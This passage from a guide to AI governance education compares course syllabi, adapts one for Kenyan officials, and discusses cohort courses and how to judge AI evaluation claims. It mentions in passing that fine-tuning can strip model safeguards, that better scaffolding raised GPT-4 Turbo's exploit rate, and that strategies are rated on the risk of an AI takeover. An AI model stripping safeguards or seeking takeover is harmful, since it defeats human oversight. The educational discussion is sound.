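Most students in the Stanford course complete three assignments, each worth 30% of the grade. The first, due in mid-October, is a philosophy paper of 3,000 to 3,500 words in which students argue about what ought to happen. Four weeks later, groups of up to three submit a policy memo with recommendations for a specific reader. The last, in December, is a lab in which students design an evaluation. Attendance counts for the remaining 10%.

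I would keep the philosophy paper before the memo in any course that has time for both.

The order makes students decide what matters before they recommend anything. When a memo's writers skip that step, they tend to leave their values unstated while letting them determine which facts to include.

Law students are graded differently because the law school has its own grading system. They take part in the group memo pass-fail, and their grade comes from a research paper of at least 25 pages, due in January. Law students had a similar assignment in spring 2025, when the course was smaller and listed only in law and international policy, according to Persily and colleagues. The instructors seem to have kept the old paper for law students and written new assignments for everyone else, which is an easy way to open a course to other departments. The last two lectures clash with the law school's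 reading period, so law students need not attend them, even though one covers antitrust and defamation law.

Schiff and Shankar's course at Purdue is organized around one project, in which students develop a governance strategy for a real company. The course covers eight topics: the corporate landscape, data systems, voluntary standards, binding law, internal controls, procurement, audits and future trends. Halfway through, students hand in a two- to three-page outline that covers the first four topics and has placeholders for the rest, which they can fill in as the course reaches them. They also record a six- to seven-minute presentation for the board. This schedule keeps students from leaving all the work to the last week and lets the teacher see early on who has misunderstood the task.

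ILINA's participants spend their last three weeks learning to do research, with exercises replacing most of the reading in the last two. They study the purpose of a good project, how to choose a question and a method, and when they have enough evidence to support a crucial claim. Abungu calls these the essential concepts for "rookies" and hopes that participants will leave equipped to make a mark in AI governance. ILINA (2024) reported that its alumni had gone on to programmes such as GovAI's research fellowship. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the research classes work, because the programme seeks out talented people, some of whom would have won fellowships anyway.

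A teacher also needs a rule about chatbots, and the courses disagree on what it should be. Stanford lets students use chatbots for assignments if they disclose how, but any invented fact or source in the work means a failing grade. Schiff and Shankar forbid students to use them to summarise the core readings or write text, and require documents with a revision history. Abungu asks participants to read for themselves before asking AI for explanations. *Generative AI* (Usdan 2025) is the most permissive, with one assignment written entirely by AI and an editorial that has AI as a co-author. Stanford's rule is probably the best for working professionals, who will use these tools in their jobs and be responsible for the mistakes.

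### A semester plan without a trial

*AI Governance in Higher Education* (Weuts, Bleher and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete plan for a 17-week semester. The paper criticizes the way universities divide the subject, teaching engineers to build AI, social scientists to assess its effects and lawyers to govern it. The plan has two weeks of introduction, three on technology and three on how AI systems fail in practice. Law, ethics and methods for involving affected people get two weeks each, and the course ends with a two-week team project and a week of presentations.

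The weeks on failure are the most useful part to borrow. Students learn to sort failures into five kinds: data that misrepresents the world, goals that the designers specified wrongly, breakdowns in conditions absent from training, people misusing the system or trusting it too much, and inadequate oversight. The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ; better data, for example, won't help a hospital whose staff accept whatever the software recommends.

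Weuts and colleagues did not test the plan on students. They built it from published research and regulations, and leave the measurement of learning outcomes to future work. They acknowledge that the field has little solid evidence about which teaching methods work, but they cite studies in which computing students engaged more with ethics when it was part of their technical courses. Those studies support one part of the plan, though in a different kind of class. The Stanford, ILINA and Purdue syllabi don't include measured results either, but the people who wrote them teach the courses.

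The timetable also fits poorly with the paper's main argument, that teachers should weave law and ethics through the technical material, because it gives technology, law and ethics separate blocks. A teacher could fix this by following one system through the whole semester, such as Amazon's abandoned recruitment software, which is among the paper's suggested cases. Students could examine its training data in the technical weeks, diagnose its bias in the weeks on failure and return to it for discrimination law. The plan has no module on computing power or on frontier developers' safety policies, so a course on frontier AI would need to add them.

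### A literature review as a map of topics

It is hard to tell from a syllabus what its author left out, but teachers can compare it with *Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), a literature review published by the Institute for Law & AI. Maas lists people who compile syllabi among his intended readers and advises them to go straight to the part they need.

He sorts research on the subject into problems, options and proposals. Research on problems covers what AI may become able to do, how it could cause harm, who is likely to build it, and what laws and public attitudes already exist. Research on options covers who could act (such as companies, chip suppliers, governments and standards bodies), what powers each has, and how other people could persuade them to use those powers. The proposals include applying existing law, licensing, pauses in development and new international institutions.

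A teacher can write a question of each kind for every topic. For advanced chips, the questions could be who makes them and where, which governments and firms could restrict their sale or monitor their use, and whether a particular export rule is a good one. A class that reads only about the export rule has to judge it without knowing what problem it addresses or what else the government could have done.

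The same exercise exposes gaps in whole courses. Neither Stanford's course nor ILINA's has a full class on persuading a company or ministry to act. Stanford's lecture on US law touches on industry lobbying, and ILINA's last class covers how to promote one's research, but a student who wants to work in advocacy would need more.

Maas estimated that his review captured at most about 70% of the work on many of the questions, and he expected it to go out of date. It lists the AI Act among rules still under development, so a teacher can use it as a source of questions but not of current law. There was also more organised research on the problem than on concrete proposals, so a teacher who samples the review evenly will get many readings about the problem and few about policies. Its long lists of forecasts and catastrophe scenarios reflect a concern with advanced AI, and a course about discrimination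 or surveillance would need a different review. Where Maas lists an issue without any sources, he had found little or no work on it, so students looking for a research topic could start there.

### Four steps of adaptation

Before adapting a syllabus, a teacher should check whether another is closer to what they need, since few people can assemble a team like Stanford's. *Artificial Intelligence, Law, & Public Policy* (Henderson, 2024) is a Princeton course that Henderson led with one teaching assistant, but he has both a law degree and a doctorate. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Reilly, 2026) may be a more realistic model for a single teacher. This Syracuse course assumes no knowledge of AI, politics or computing, and visitors can download any page of its website. For a short seminar, *Algorithmic Republic* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a 1.5-credit course at Columbia for policy students.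 Usdan's syllabus has a licence that lets anyone copy and alter it with credit. For the others, asking before reusing whole passages is polite and safer.

The teacher should write down who the students are, how many hours they will spend in class, how many they can spend reading, and what they should be able to do at the end. Harvard Kennedy School's aims are a good starting point. Its students should be able to read primary governance documents critically, connect a system's technical features to the instruments for overseeing it, and formulate and evaluate proposals. Total hours matter more than the number of weeks. Purdue's course runs for either 16 weeks or eight, and both versions cover the same eight topics because the shorter one moves twice as fast. A course with half the total hours would have to drop topics.

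Before cutting sessions from a syllabus, a teacher can list what students must already know to follow each one. If a remaining session depends on one that will be cut, the teacher has to move the essential content elsewhere. For example, half an hour on how developers train models may be enough for students to follow a later class on compute thresholds.

**A teacher can often cut the readings** to one text per question, or two if they disagree. Purdue and ILINA separate required texts from optional ones, which makes a first cut easy. Texts that appear on two independent lists are also worth a closer look. Stanford and ILINA both assign a Federation of American Scientists article on companies' preparedness frameworks, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* by Stephen Casper and colleagues. Every link then needs testing. Five of ILINA's links to law papers are temporary download addresses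 that expired after five minutes, so anyone who copies that list will have to find those papers by title.

The teacher should work out why each statute is in the syllabus and look for a domestic law that serves the same purpose. For instance, the national data protection act might replace a Californian privacy law. Some foreign law should stay, because officials in a country that imports its AI systems still need to know what the EU and California require of the companies that build them.

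### Six weeks for public officials

Suppose twenty officials from several Kenyan ministries can meet for two hours a week for six weeks, and can read for two hours before each meeting. Stanford's 20 lectures take 30 hours, but the officials have only 12 hours of meetings. The plan below drops eight lectures and shortens the other twelve from a total of 18 hours to 12.

| Week | Question for the officials | Stanford lectures used |
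|---|---|---|
| 1 | How fast might AI change, and how does a model work? | 1, 3 |
| 2 | What can go wrong when a public agency uses AI? | 4, 6 |
| 3 | What does the law already require? | 7, 8 |
| 4 | Where do chips and models come from, and who controls the supply? | 9, 11, 12 |
| 5 | How far can a ministry trust a company's own tests? | 13, 14 |
| 6 | How much evidence does a government need before it acts? | 20 |

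The version for officials omits the lectures on history, disinformation, labour and competition, data access, copyright, AI agents, human identity, and antitrust and defamation. Most of these topics matter, but they bear less directly on the decisions officials have to make. *POL 526 Syllabus* (Schiff, 2024), for a Purdue course on AI in public administration, has aims that suit officials better than Stanford's. Students assess how technology changes dealings between government and citizens, and how it affects transparency, accountability and officials' discretion.

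In week 1, everyone reads Helen Toner's essay on unresolved debates about AI's future and her three-page explanation of basic terms. Half the group also reads an extract from *AI 2027* and the other half an extract from *AI as Normal Technology*, and each half explains its text to the other. Week 2 replaces the mathematical papers on fairness with a study that Purdue assigns, in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because less money had been spent on Black patients' care, it underestimated how sick they were. Officials who buy software can apply this lesson by asking suppliers exactly what their systems predict.

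Week 3 needs the most new material. The first hour covers Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, the public procurement rules and any AI bill before parliament. The second covers SB 53 and the Future of Life Institute's short summary of the AI Act, so that officials know which documents a foreign developer already has to produce. Week 4 drops a Stanford reading on the abandoned AI Diffusion Framework and keeps an article on AI governance in Africa by Jane Munga and a co-author.

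In week 5 the officials read the article on preparedness frameworks, then go through a recent system card and list what they would still want to ask the developer. The last session covers the paper by Casper and colleagues and a short proposal for evidence-based AI policy by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, which Stanford assigns together. The group debates ILINA's question about who should have to prove what before a government imposes stricter rules.

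The adapted course keeps only one written assignment, the group memo. Each group of three addresses its memo to a senior official in one of its own ministries and submits an outline in week 3, as at Purdue, with gaps for topics not yet covered. One paragraph of the memo has to state what the recommendation would sacrifice and why that is acceptable, which retains a small part of the philosophy paper. The groups present their memos in the second hour of week 6.

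If most of the officials are from the labour ministry, the lecture on labour and competition should replace most of week 4. Week 3 is the most likely to overrun, whoever attends, and if it does, the teacher should cut SB 53 before any of the Kenyan law.

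## Running or taking an online cohort course

Most people who want to learn AI governance, unlike officials who study together at a ministry, have no colleagues to argue with and no employer who notices when they don't turn up. A cohort course is the nearest substitute. BlueDot Impact grew out of a team that began teaching governance this way in 2022, and teachers and volunteers in several countries have since built courses on its material.

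### How a cohort course works

BlueDot Impact rejects about 75% of applicants to its current governance course, and says most of those rejected are reasonable candidates who applied for the wrong course. According to the *AI Governance Course* page for the 2024 version, when BlueDot was using the brand AI Safety Fundamentals, four mistakes accounted for 92% of rejected applications. The organisers also advised applicants to describe their own part in any project they mention, and to check that a stranger can open the link to their CV.

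The organisers then form groups. In 2023 they grouped people by how much they already knew about policy. For the current course, applicants say when they are free and BlueDot tries to find a group that fits. Group size limits how long each person can speak. In the 2024 course each student met with about five others, so in a two-hour session everyone could speak for up to 20 minutes. In a group of nine, each would get about 13 minutes.

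Before each session of the current course, students spend four to five hours on readings and exercises. The facilitator, whom BlueDot calls a Teaching Fellow, works in AI governance and is there to keep the discussion useful, not to lecture. The main obstacle is students who haven't done the reading. In *How I facilitate* (2026), Chris Strahle of BlueDot Impact describes letting them listen silently, but this still disrupted the session, and they often came unprepared again. Strahle now sends a reminder two days ahead and, near the start of the session, asks anyone who hasn't prepared to move to another one. BlueDot can do this because it runs many groups across time zones. A volunteer with only one group might do better to set less reading or start with 20 minutes of silent reading.

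Facilitators' time is a large part of the cost. For the round that began in January 2022, Cambridge Effective Altruism, which then ran the programme, offered facilitators £800 for about four hours a week over eight weeks, or £25 an hour. Applicants for the role had to know at least half the readings already. The previous summer, 30 facilitators had led 170 participants, and at that ratio their pay would come to about £140 per participant. BlueDot put the full cost of its 2024 course at roughly £600 per participant. The two figures come from different years, but they suggest that most of the money went on work other than leading discussions, such as writing the curriculum, reading applications and arranging groups.

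A six-week course for 24 people, in four groups of six, takes 96 hours of volunteer facilitators' time if each group needs four hours a week. Someone also has to read the applications and find a time that suits everyone in each group.

### From a 12-week course to a 40-hour one

The post that announced the first programme, *AI Governance Course*, said the field had no introduction that could reach many people and still offer breadth, depth, accountability and career information. Organisers of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative designed the curriculum with Richard Ngo, then on OpenAI's policy team. Later versions kept the course's small groups, but its length changed several times.

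| Version | Duration | Time needed | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 programme | 11 weeks | 2–4 hours a week | 22–44 hours |
| 2023 and 2024 course | 12 weeks | 5 hours a week | 60 hours |
| Fast-track, early 2025 | 5 days | 3 hours a day | 15 hours |
| First Frontier AI Governance course | 5 days or 5 weeks | 5 hours a day or week | 25 hours |
| Frontier AI Governance, late 2026 | 6 days or 6 weeks | 6–7 hours a day or week | 40 hours |

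For the course that began in July 2023, BlueDot Impact (2023) planned eight weeks of reading and discussion and a four-week project. Each week would include up to two hours of reading, 90 minutes of discussion and an hour-long Q&A with an expert. By 2024 the weekly session had grown to two hours. Students chose their own projects, met weekly with others working on similar ones, and could use the result as a writing sample in job applications.

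*AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* lists the 2023 readings, with one addition by the person who posted it online. The course readings form a single argument when read in order. The first week explained machine learning. The next two covered how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and why it is hard to make safe. Week 4 introduced standards and regulation as a response. Week 5 covered non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI from people the rules don't reach, and week 6 covered international agreements. The last two weeks covered further proposals and careers.

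A newcomer could follow this easily but would have found it hard to dispute. BlueDot wrote seven of the 23 readings for weeks 2 to 6. Judging by their titles, none of the 23 argues that the danger is exaggerated, so a student who doubted the premise in week 2 got little help in explaining why.

AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track* compressed the curriculum into five days and left out the project. It required basic knowledge of machine learning and assumed that students knew how a bill becomes a law. The last unit, BlueDot Impact's *Proposals to Govern AI*, allowed 80 minutes for texts on conditional safety commitments, computing power and defensive technology. The final round of the course started on February 24, 2025.

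BlueDot last updated the older curriculum in April 2025, according to BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course*, and by July it was listed as a course to take alone. The outline labelled 2024–2025, in BlueDot Impact's *Governance at Frontier AI Companies*, is more of a survey than the 2023 list. It still has eight units, but they include AI's potential benefits as well as its risks, the tools available to policymakers, how governments regulate AI today, and how the leading companies govern themselves.

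By then BlueDot Impact had decided to rebuild its courses from scratch. OpenAI had announced o3, a model trained to reason through hard problems, in December 2024, and after seeing the model's test results, BlueDot concluded that its courses were not comprehensive enough for what was coming. Staff interviewed more than 50 people who work on AI safety, then planned a set of courses around "defence in depth", the principle that several independent safeguards are better than one because any of them may fail. Governance contributes to all five safeguards in this scheme: preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting dangerous abilities, constraining harmful actions, withstanding those that get through, and adapting to a changed economy.

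The first version of BlueDot Impact's Frontier AI Governance course took 25 hours, and BlueDot recommended taking its AGI Strategy course beforehand. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The current version requires no earlier course, though BlueDot says some familiarity with AI's capabilities and risks will help.

The biggest change is that students now judge evidence, compare rival plans and defend a position in writing, with a short exercise in nearly every unit. In 2023 they learned a case for governing AI and then wrote about a topic of their choice. The new approach is better training for anyone who will have to advise an official. But students no longer finish with a substantial piece of work from a four-week project, so anyone who needs a writing sample will have to write one afterwards.

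### The first two units: claims and institutions

In Unit 1, students learn to judge claims about AI by practicing on independent evaluations and system cards. In the discussion, they play members of a fictional, government-backed oversight board.

Unit 2 covers what exists in place of that board. BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies* begins with an article on a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models. The article concludes that it is unclear whether any existing law required someone to report the incident. Students then read about the prospects for American legislation up to 2027, China's use of standards and evaluations where other countries might pass a law, and what Britain can do abroad without a new law.

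Students map the institutions and note which have the legal authority to act and which have the staff, access and technical skill to do it. BlueDot expects most institutions to have only one of these. METR, for example, can test a model but cannot order a company to hand one over. A ministry may have the legal authority but lack the staff, access or skill to use it. This exercise is probably the easiest part of the course to reuse, since a teacher anywhere can ask students to map their own country's institutions.

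### Comparing strategies in Unit 3

Unit 3 takes up plans for a world with much more powerful AI. It has almost four hours of reading, in two parts.

*Visions of Victory*, the first part of BlueDot Impact's course, starts with a strategy for governments that don't know how fast AI will advance. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that making AI safer doesn't have to slow it down, because some policies would reduce risk with little effect on innovation. They argue that governments should avoid overregulating now while they build the capacity to act later. Students read the outline of the strategy, two policy proposals of their choice and the authors' replies to objections. A group could add another objection by asking how long a government would need to build this capacity, and what happens if AI advances faster.

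Students then place the strategy on a map by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank known as IAPS. Its report sorts nine "strategic visions" along two axes. One runs from private to government control of AI, and the other from centralised to distributed control. A single laboratory run by a state would be in the centralised, governmental corner, for instance, and many competing companies would be in the opposite one. The report rates each vision on four things:

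- the risk that someone, or an AI system, takes over
- the risk of war
- how far power would become concentrated
- whether the vision is feasible

Another part of the report covers which policy objectives are worth pursuing whichever vision one prefers. This may be the most useful part for officials, who seldom get to choose a grand strategy but often have to decide whether to fund a testing team. BlueDot has students read the table of ratings near the beginning. A facilitator could instead give each student one vision to rate before anyone sees the table, because people who have committed to a rating will argue about the report's reasons more carefully.

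The last required text is *AI Governance at the Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It looks more closely at five proposals for the United States, from industry, academia, civil society, and the federal and state governments. For each, it considers which risks matter and who should have the main job of overseeing frontier AI, who gets tasks to carry out, and whether the proposed tools would achieve the aims. Students can ask the same questions of any proposal they meet later.

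The policy part of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* is optional in BlueDot's course but should be compulsory. BlueDot points out that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something close to Winter and Bullock's strategy, although they expect a very different future, and asks students to find where the two pairs really disagree. Few questions in the course are better for separating a disagreement about forecasts from one about policy.

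The axes of the IAPS map show who would control AI but not how fast anyone should develop it, which is the subject of the second part of the unit. In BlueDot Impact's *Face off*, students assume international coordination is possible and choose between two plans. Under Plan S, governments halt the development of frontier models. Under Plan A, they let it continue, but only while it meets safety conditions that other countries can verify.

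Students have 50 minutes for the texts, four of which come from the scenario *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* sets out both plans and is sympathetic to Plan S, but recommends Plan A. People seldom give the best account of a plan they have decided against, so BlueDot sensibly adds a summary of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does want development to stop.

For each plan, students trace how the first step is supposed to lead to a good outcome, and identify what the plan depends on most and its worst possible failure. They compare how well countries would comply, how competent the institutions would have to be, how much power each plan would concentrate, and when development could restart or speed up. They also list what both plans would need in place before a crisis. Students may reject both plans, but then they have to name a premise the plans share, say why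 they reject it, and explain what follows. This keeps them from simply dismissing both plans as unrealistic.

The unit also has an exercise called "Argue it out (with yourself)". BlueDot revises the whole unit often. In March 2026, the first part listed only the CSET report and two texts on the IAPS map, one of them a short introduction to the other. Winter and Bullock published their essay on April 20, and BlueDot later put it first. So people who took the course in the same year may have read quite different texts.

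### Testing a plan, taking a side and planning a career

In Unit 4, students test the plan they liked best against an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that institutions can't keep up. BlueDot Impact's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion* includes CSET's models of automated research and OpenAI's description of its own. BlueDot warns students that more code and more experiments may not speed up progress proportionately, since people and computing power may still limit it.

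Other readings question the plans themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that states will race, and proposes deterrence through sabotage, so that any country seeking dominance could expect rivals to attack its data centres. Michael Nielsen argues that the deeper danger is the power that scientific understanding gives to whoever has it, even if nobody loses control of an AI system. BlueDot's course designer comments on the readings in the first person, calling the sabotage idea roughly accurate already, then listing weaknesses such as unclear red lines and that sabotage only delays a rival. In a comment on Ngo's essay about centralised and distributed agents, the designer says that the application to governance is not Ngo's. Students can tell the source from the teacher's opinion, which many syllabi make difficult.

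In BlueDot Impact's exercise *Governance Under Acceleration*, students identify the first point at which the chosen plan would fail and how it would fail. They then repair the plan, for example by adding a clause that makes emergency powers expire, and check whether the repair gives someone too much power. Finally, they write a one-page brief on how the plan would have to change and the trade-offs involved.

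In Unit 5, students take a position on one of several contested questions, and BlueDot Impact has finished the pages for two of them. *How should we handle open weights as models get more capable?* covers models that anyone can download. Students write about a page on where they stand, what would change their minds, and whether their answer is consistent with the vision they preferred in Unit 3. In the introduction, BlueDot calls the old question of whether to be open "no longer live" because good open models are already plentiful. That is a fair description of the market, but it pushes students towards one side before they have read anything.

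The other finished page, BlueDot Impact's *When, if ever, should frontier development be slowed*, has four short readings: a public appeal by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, a company's conditional promise, an account of what OpenAI did in practice, and MIRI's treaty. Students who favour a restriction must say what it covers, who decides, on what evidence, and what would end it. They must also answer the strongest objection from either Nick Bostrom or Nora Belrose, who wrote that a pause would probably backfire.

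The outline had three more pages, all labelled "wip" (work in progress). They cover how much direct control governments should have over AGI, the prospects for international AI governance, and how to handle the geopolitics of AI capabilities that could be used for both peaceful and catastrophic ends. The labels appeared in June 2026 on BlueDot Impact's *Contested Questions in AI Governance* and were still there in late August on its *The Proposal Landscape*. No later public copy of the outline shows the pages completed, so applicants who care about these topics may want to ask about them before enrolling. The gap on international governance is the most awkward because the comparison in Unit 3 starts from the assumption that countries can coordinate.

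Unit 6 is about the student's own career. BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point* has students write down what they now believe, which two or three uncertainties matter most, what needs doing and what they could contribute. They choose one thing to work on for six months and one action for the next 30 days, and the group looks for the strongest argument that the plan is wrong. This is a sensible end to a course for people who may change jobs. In a university course, where many students don't plan to, a policy memo would be a better use of the time.

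### Courses built on BlueDot's material

In 2024 BlueDot Impact let friends, student societies and workplace groups run their own versions if they followed its guidance. Its *Sitemap* (2026) lists a newer post on the subject, so organisers should check the current terms.

Michelle Nie taught a course from the 2023 curriculum at Sciences Po in Paris in June 2024, and published the slides and class activities to go with it. Teachers who want the older, step-by-step course can start from these materials, which a reading list lacks. The licence lets anyone adapt them if they credit Nie. Nie also asks people to share their versions on the same terms, but the licence doesn't require this.

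Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) changed the format more. Its *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* lasts eight weeks, meets in person for two hours a week over a meal, and requires no work outside the meetings. In the past it accepted about half of more than 100 applicants. AISST's page does not credit BlueDot, but there is an indirect connection through BASIS, a student group at Berkeley. The syllabus BASIS adapted from Harvard's opens with a video on neural networks and Buchanan's paper on the AI triad, both of which were in the first week of BlueDot's 2023 course. Dropping the homework solves Strahle's problem with unprepared students, though it leaves much less time for reading.

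The Canadian group AIGS offers a course that treats BlueDot's as a prerequisite and covers topics it leaves out. The six self-paced units cover Canada's position as a middle power, ways to influence policy from inside and outside government, the country's AI organisations, technical tools, past and present measures, and proposals for the future. The material dates from October 2025, and AIGS no longer has the capacity to update it. BlueDot's course has since changed, so a Canadian who takes it now will practise comparing global strategies but may not learn the basics that AIGS assumed.

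ENAIS and AIS Hungary, two European AI safety groups, created Deep Dive for people who have finished an introductory course. The course has nine weeks of study and a final project, and compares approaches across countries. More than 80 people expressed interest before applications opened, which suggests demand for a second course after BlueDot's.

### What the job figures can't show

In November 2026, BlueDot Impact reported more than 10,000 alumni and said that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. In 2025 it reported training about 5,000 people, around 1,000 of whom (20%) were in "high-impact jobs". The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 2025 figure has no time limit and may include people who already had such jobs when they enrolled.

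Both figures cover all of BlueDot's courses, including those on technical safety and biosecurity, so neither is a success rate for governance. BlueDot also decides which jobs count as impactful, and does not define "impactful" alongside either figure.

Even a precise figure would not show how many people got their jobs because of the course. BlueDot chooses applicants partly for their promise, and many are already trying to enter the field. It also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people leaving their jobs to work on AI safety, so some graduates may have changed jobs because of the money. The people it rejects for choosing the wrong course would make a poor comparison, since they wanted something else. In 2023 BlueDot expected to turn people away for lack of space. A fairer test would have been to draw lots among applicants it rated equally and compare the careers of those it admitted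 and those it turned away a year later. Until someone does this, what the course teaches is a better reason to choose it than the job figures, which are a sign that its graduates are well connected.

### Frontier risk and American examples

The main criticism of the course is that it is narrow. No unit is about discrimination, surveillance or work, although these are the AI problems that most regulators deal with now. Much of the course also rests on the assumption that AI may soon surpass people. Students can disagree about what to do, but in Unit 4 they have to suppose that an intelligence explosion has begun, and the reading that presents Narayanan and Kapoor's more sceptical view is optional.

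BlueDot's course focuses on advanced AI by design. BlueDot says the course is for people who ask how to govern systems that might be smarter than humans within a few years, and wants students to study the decisions that governments will face as a handful of companies build them. Its broader aim is to train people to work on making AI safe, and a course that gave equal time to hiring software would serve that aim less well. This focus is reasonable as long as applicants understand what they are choosing, but the high rejection rate suggests that many don't.

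The reliance on American examples is harder to defend on these grounds. BlueDot says students also examine how institutions and politics affect what can work in different countries. Some tilt is natural because most leading AI companies are American, but Unit 2 has readings on the United States, China and Britain and none with the EU in its title, although the EU has binding rules for the largest models. European students could replace the article on American legislation with one on how the European Commission enforces the AI Act and still do the mapping exercise as written.

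## Deciding how much technology to teach

BlueDot's 2023 course opened with machine learning, while its current course opens by teaching students to judge claims about particular models. Both count as technical grounding, but they teach different skills.

A teacher can teach the technology in a block at the start, teach it within each policy topic, or explain it only when students need it to answer a policy question. Many courses mix these designs, and Stanford's uses all three.

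### Where the technology can go

ILINA's first two weeks cover computers and coding, then neural networks. Abungu includes a practical demonstration in each, and all five required items are videos, so someone who has never programmed can prepare at home. In week 3 participants read a paper on the alignment problem "from a deep learning perspective", which would be hard to follow without the week on neural networks.

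Stanford covers the technology in one 90-minute lecture. Persily and colleagues include how developers train neural networks, what changes as models get larger, and several techniques that affect who can use a model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, and people who have the weights can use it to remove safeguards. Quantization stores the weights less precisely, so the model runs on cheaper machines. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. The readings come to 93 pages and a video, which is a lot for a course with no prerequisites. Stephen Wolfram's explanation of ChatGPT takes up 75 of those pages, and most policy students could skip it.

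An opening block gives all students the same vocabulary, so a guest speaker in week 7 can mention fine-tuning without defining it. But students learn the details weeks before they use them, and can't yet tell which ones will matter.

Stanford's later lecture on evaluations teaches the technology as part of the policy topic. Students learn how test results inform decisions about releasing a model, giving outsiders access to it and reporting on it. They also learn why a result may mislead, for instance because the test questions were in the training data (known as contamination). Harvard Kennedy School also treats evaluations as governance tools in their own right. BlueDot's first unit, *State of Play at the Frontier*, takes a similar approach. This approach shows students immediately why a technical detail matters, but the teacher has to know both the technology and the policy in every session.

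Stanford's lecture on copyright teaches the technology that students need to answer legal questions. To decide whether a developer has copied a book, they need to know that models sometimes memorise training text and repeat it word for word. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, an assigned paper, shows why a matching passage doesn't prove that the developer used the book. Another paper questions "unlearning", the attempt to remove particular information from a trained model, which matters to a court deciding what remedy to order.

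None of this requires students to know how a network adjusts its weights. Explaining technology only when it is needed takes the least time and suits lawyers, who are used to starting from a dispute and working out which facts will decide it. But the teacher decides in advance which questions have a technical side, so students may get little practice at noticing technical assumptions on their own.

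### Knowing how a network learns, and judging a claim

The basics of training are quick to explain. After each prediction, an algorithm changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and the computer repeats this an enormous number of times. A student can understand this and still not know whether to believe a company's claim that its model reasons at graduate level.

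That takes knowledge of measurement. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) tells policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, of which experts with doctorates answer only 65% correctly. Two of the paper's four authors, Anka Reuel and Sanmi Koyejo, also teach the Stanford course.

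They consider three claims that a high score might support. The narrowest is that the model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences, and the test mostly supports it. A broader claim, that the model can answer specialised questions across the sciences, needs more evidence, because the test has no medicine or engineering and no open-ended questions. GPQA gives little support to the claim that the model has general reasoning abilities. That claim may still be true, but it would need other evidence.

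Salaudeen and colleagues break the comparison of claim and test into five questions, each about a kind of validity:

- Does the test cover all the relevant cases? (content)
- Do its results agree with an established standard? (criterion)
- Does it measure the abstract quality it is supposed to measure? (construct)
- Do the results hold in other settings? (external)
- What happens when people rely on the results? (consequential)

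Anyone who has designed a survey or an exam will recognise most of these. Reuel discusses several in the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, which a teacher could use with a group that prefers listening to reading.

A policy student can become good at judging claims with little knowledge of computing, but needs some. Someone who doesn't know that models learn from huge collections of text is unlikely to suspect contamination, which occurs when that text includes the questions used to test the model.

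Low scores are even easier to misread. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In one cybersecurity test on a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software and tools that help a model work through a task. The model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. An official who had read only the earlier result might have concluded that the model was harmless.

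### A score that doesn't justify the decision

Suppose a ministry is considering a chatbot that would answer questions about welfare benefits without staff checking its answers. The supplier reports that the model correctly answered 92% of 500 multiple-choice questions about the benefit rules. The minister's adviser proposes approving the chatbot.

Each test question gives all the relevant facts and four possible answers. Real claimants leave facts out because they don't know that a partner's income or the date they moved house affects the result. The right response is then to ask for the missing fact, but the test doesn't measure whether the model does this.

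Suppose, for example, that 120 of every 200 real enquiries leave out something essential. If the model handles 92% of the complete enquiries correctly but only half of the incomplete ones, it gets about 74 of the 80 complete enquiries and 60 of the 120 incomplete ones right, which is 134 out of 200, or 67%. The service could therefore fail a third of its users even if the supplier's figure is accurate.

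The score shows that the model can apply the rules when it has the facts. To justify the decision, the ministry would need to test the model on a sample of real enquiries, with experienced caseworkers marking the answers. It would also need to know how often its own staff get such enquiries right. If staff answer 60% correctly, the chatbot might be an improvement. Students often forget this comparison, and it can change the recommendation.

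The same gap affects tests of frontier models. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that correctly answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but it may do better or worse on real work, which doesn't come from a standard set.

A better-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% reliability, based on more than a hundred software tasks. A student who takes a two-hour horizon to mean that an agent can do any two-hour job has misunderstood the measure. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR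 also acknowledges possible selection bias, since the people who build such tests mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two.

### Reading three documents in BlueDot's first unit

BlueDot turns these questions into a practical exercise with about two hours and ten minutes of required material. Students start with outside evaluations, move on to an independent investigation of an incident and finish with the developer's own system card. Their template for evaluating claims includes a row for external validity.

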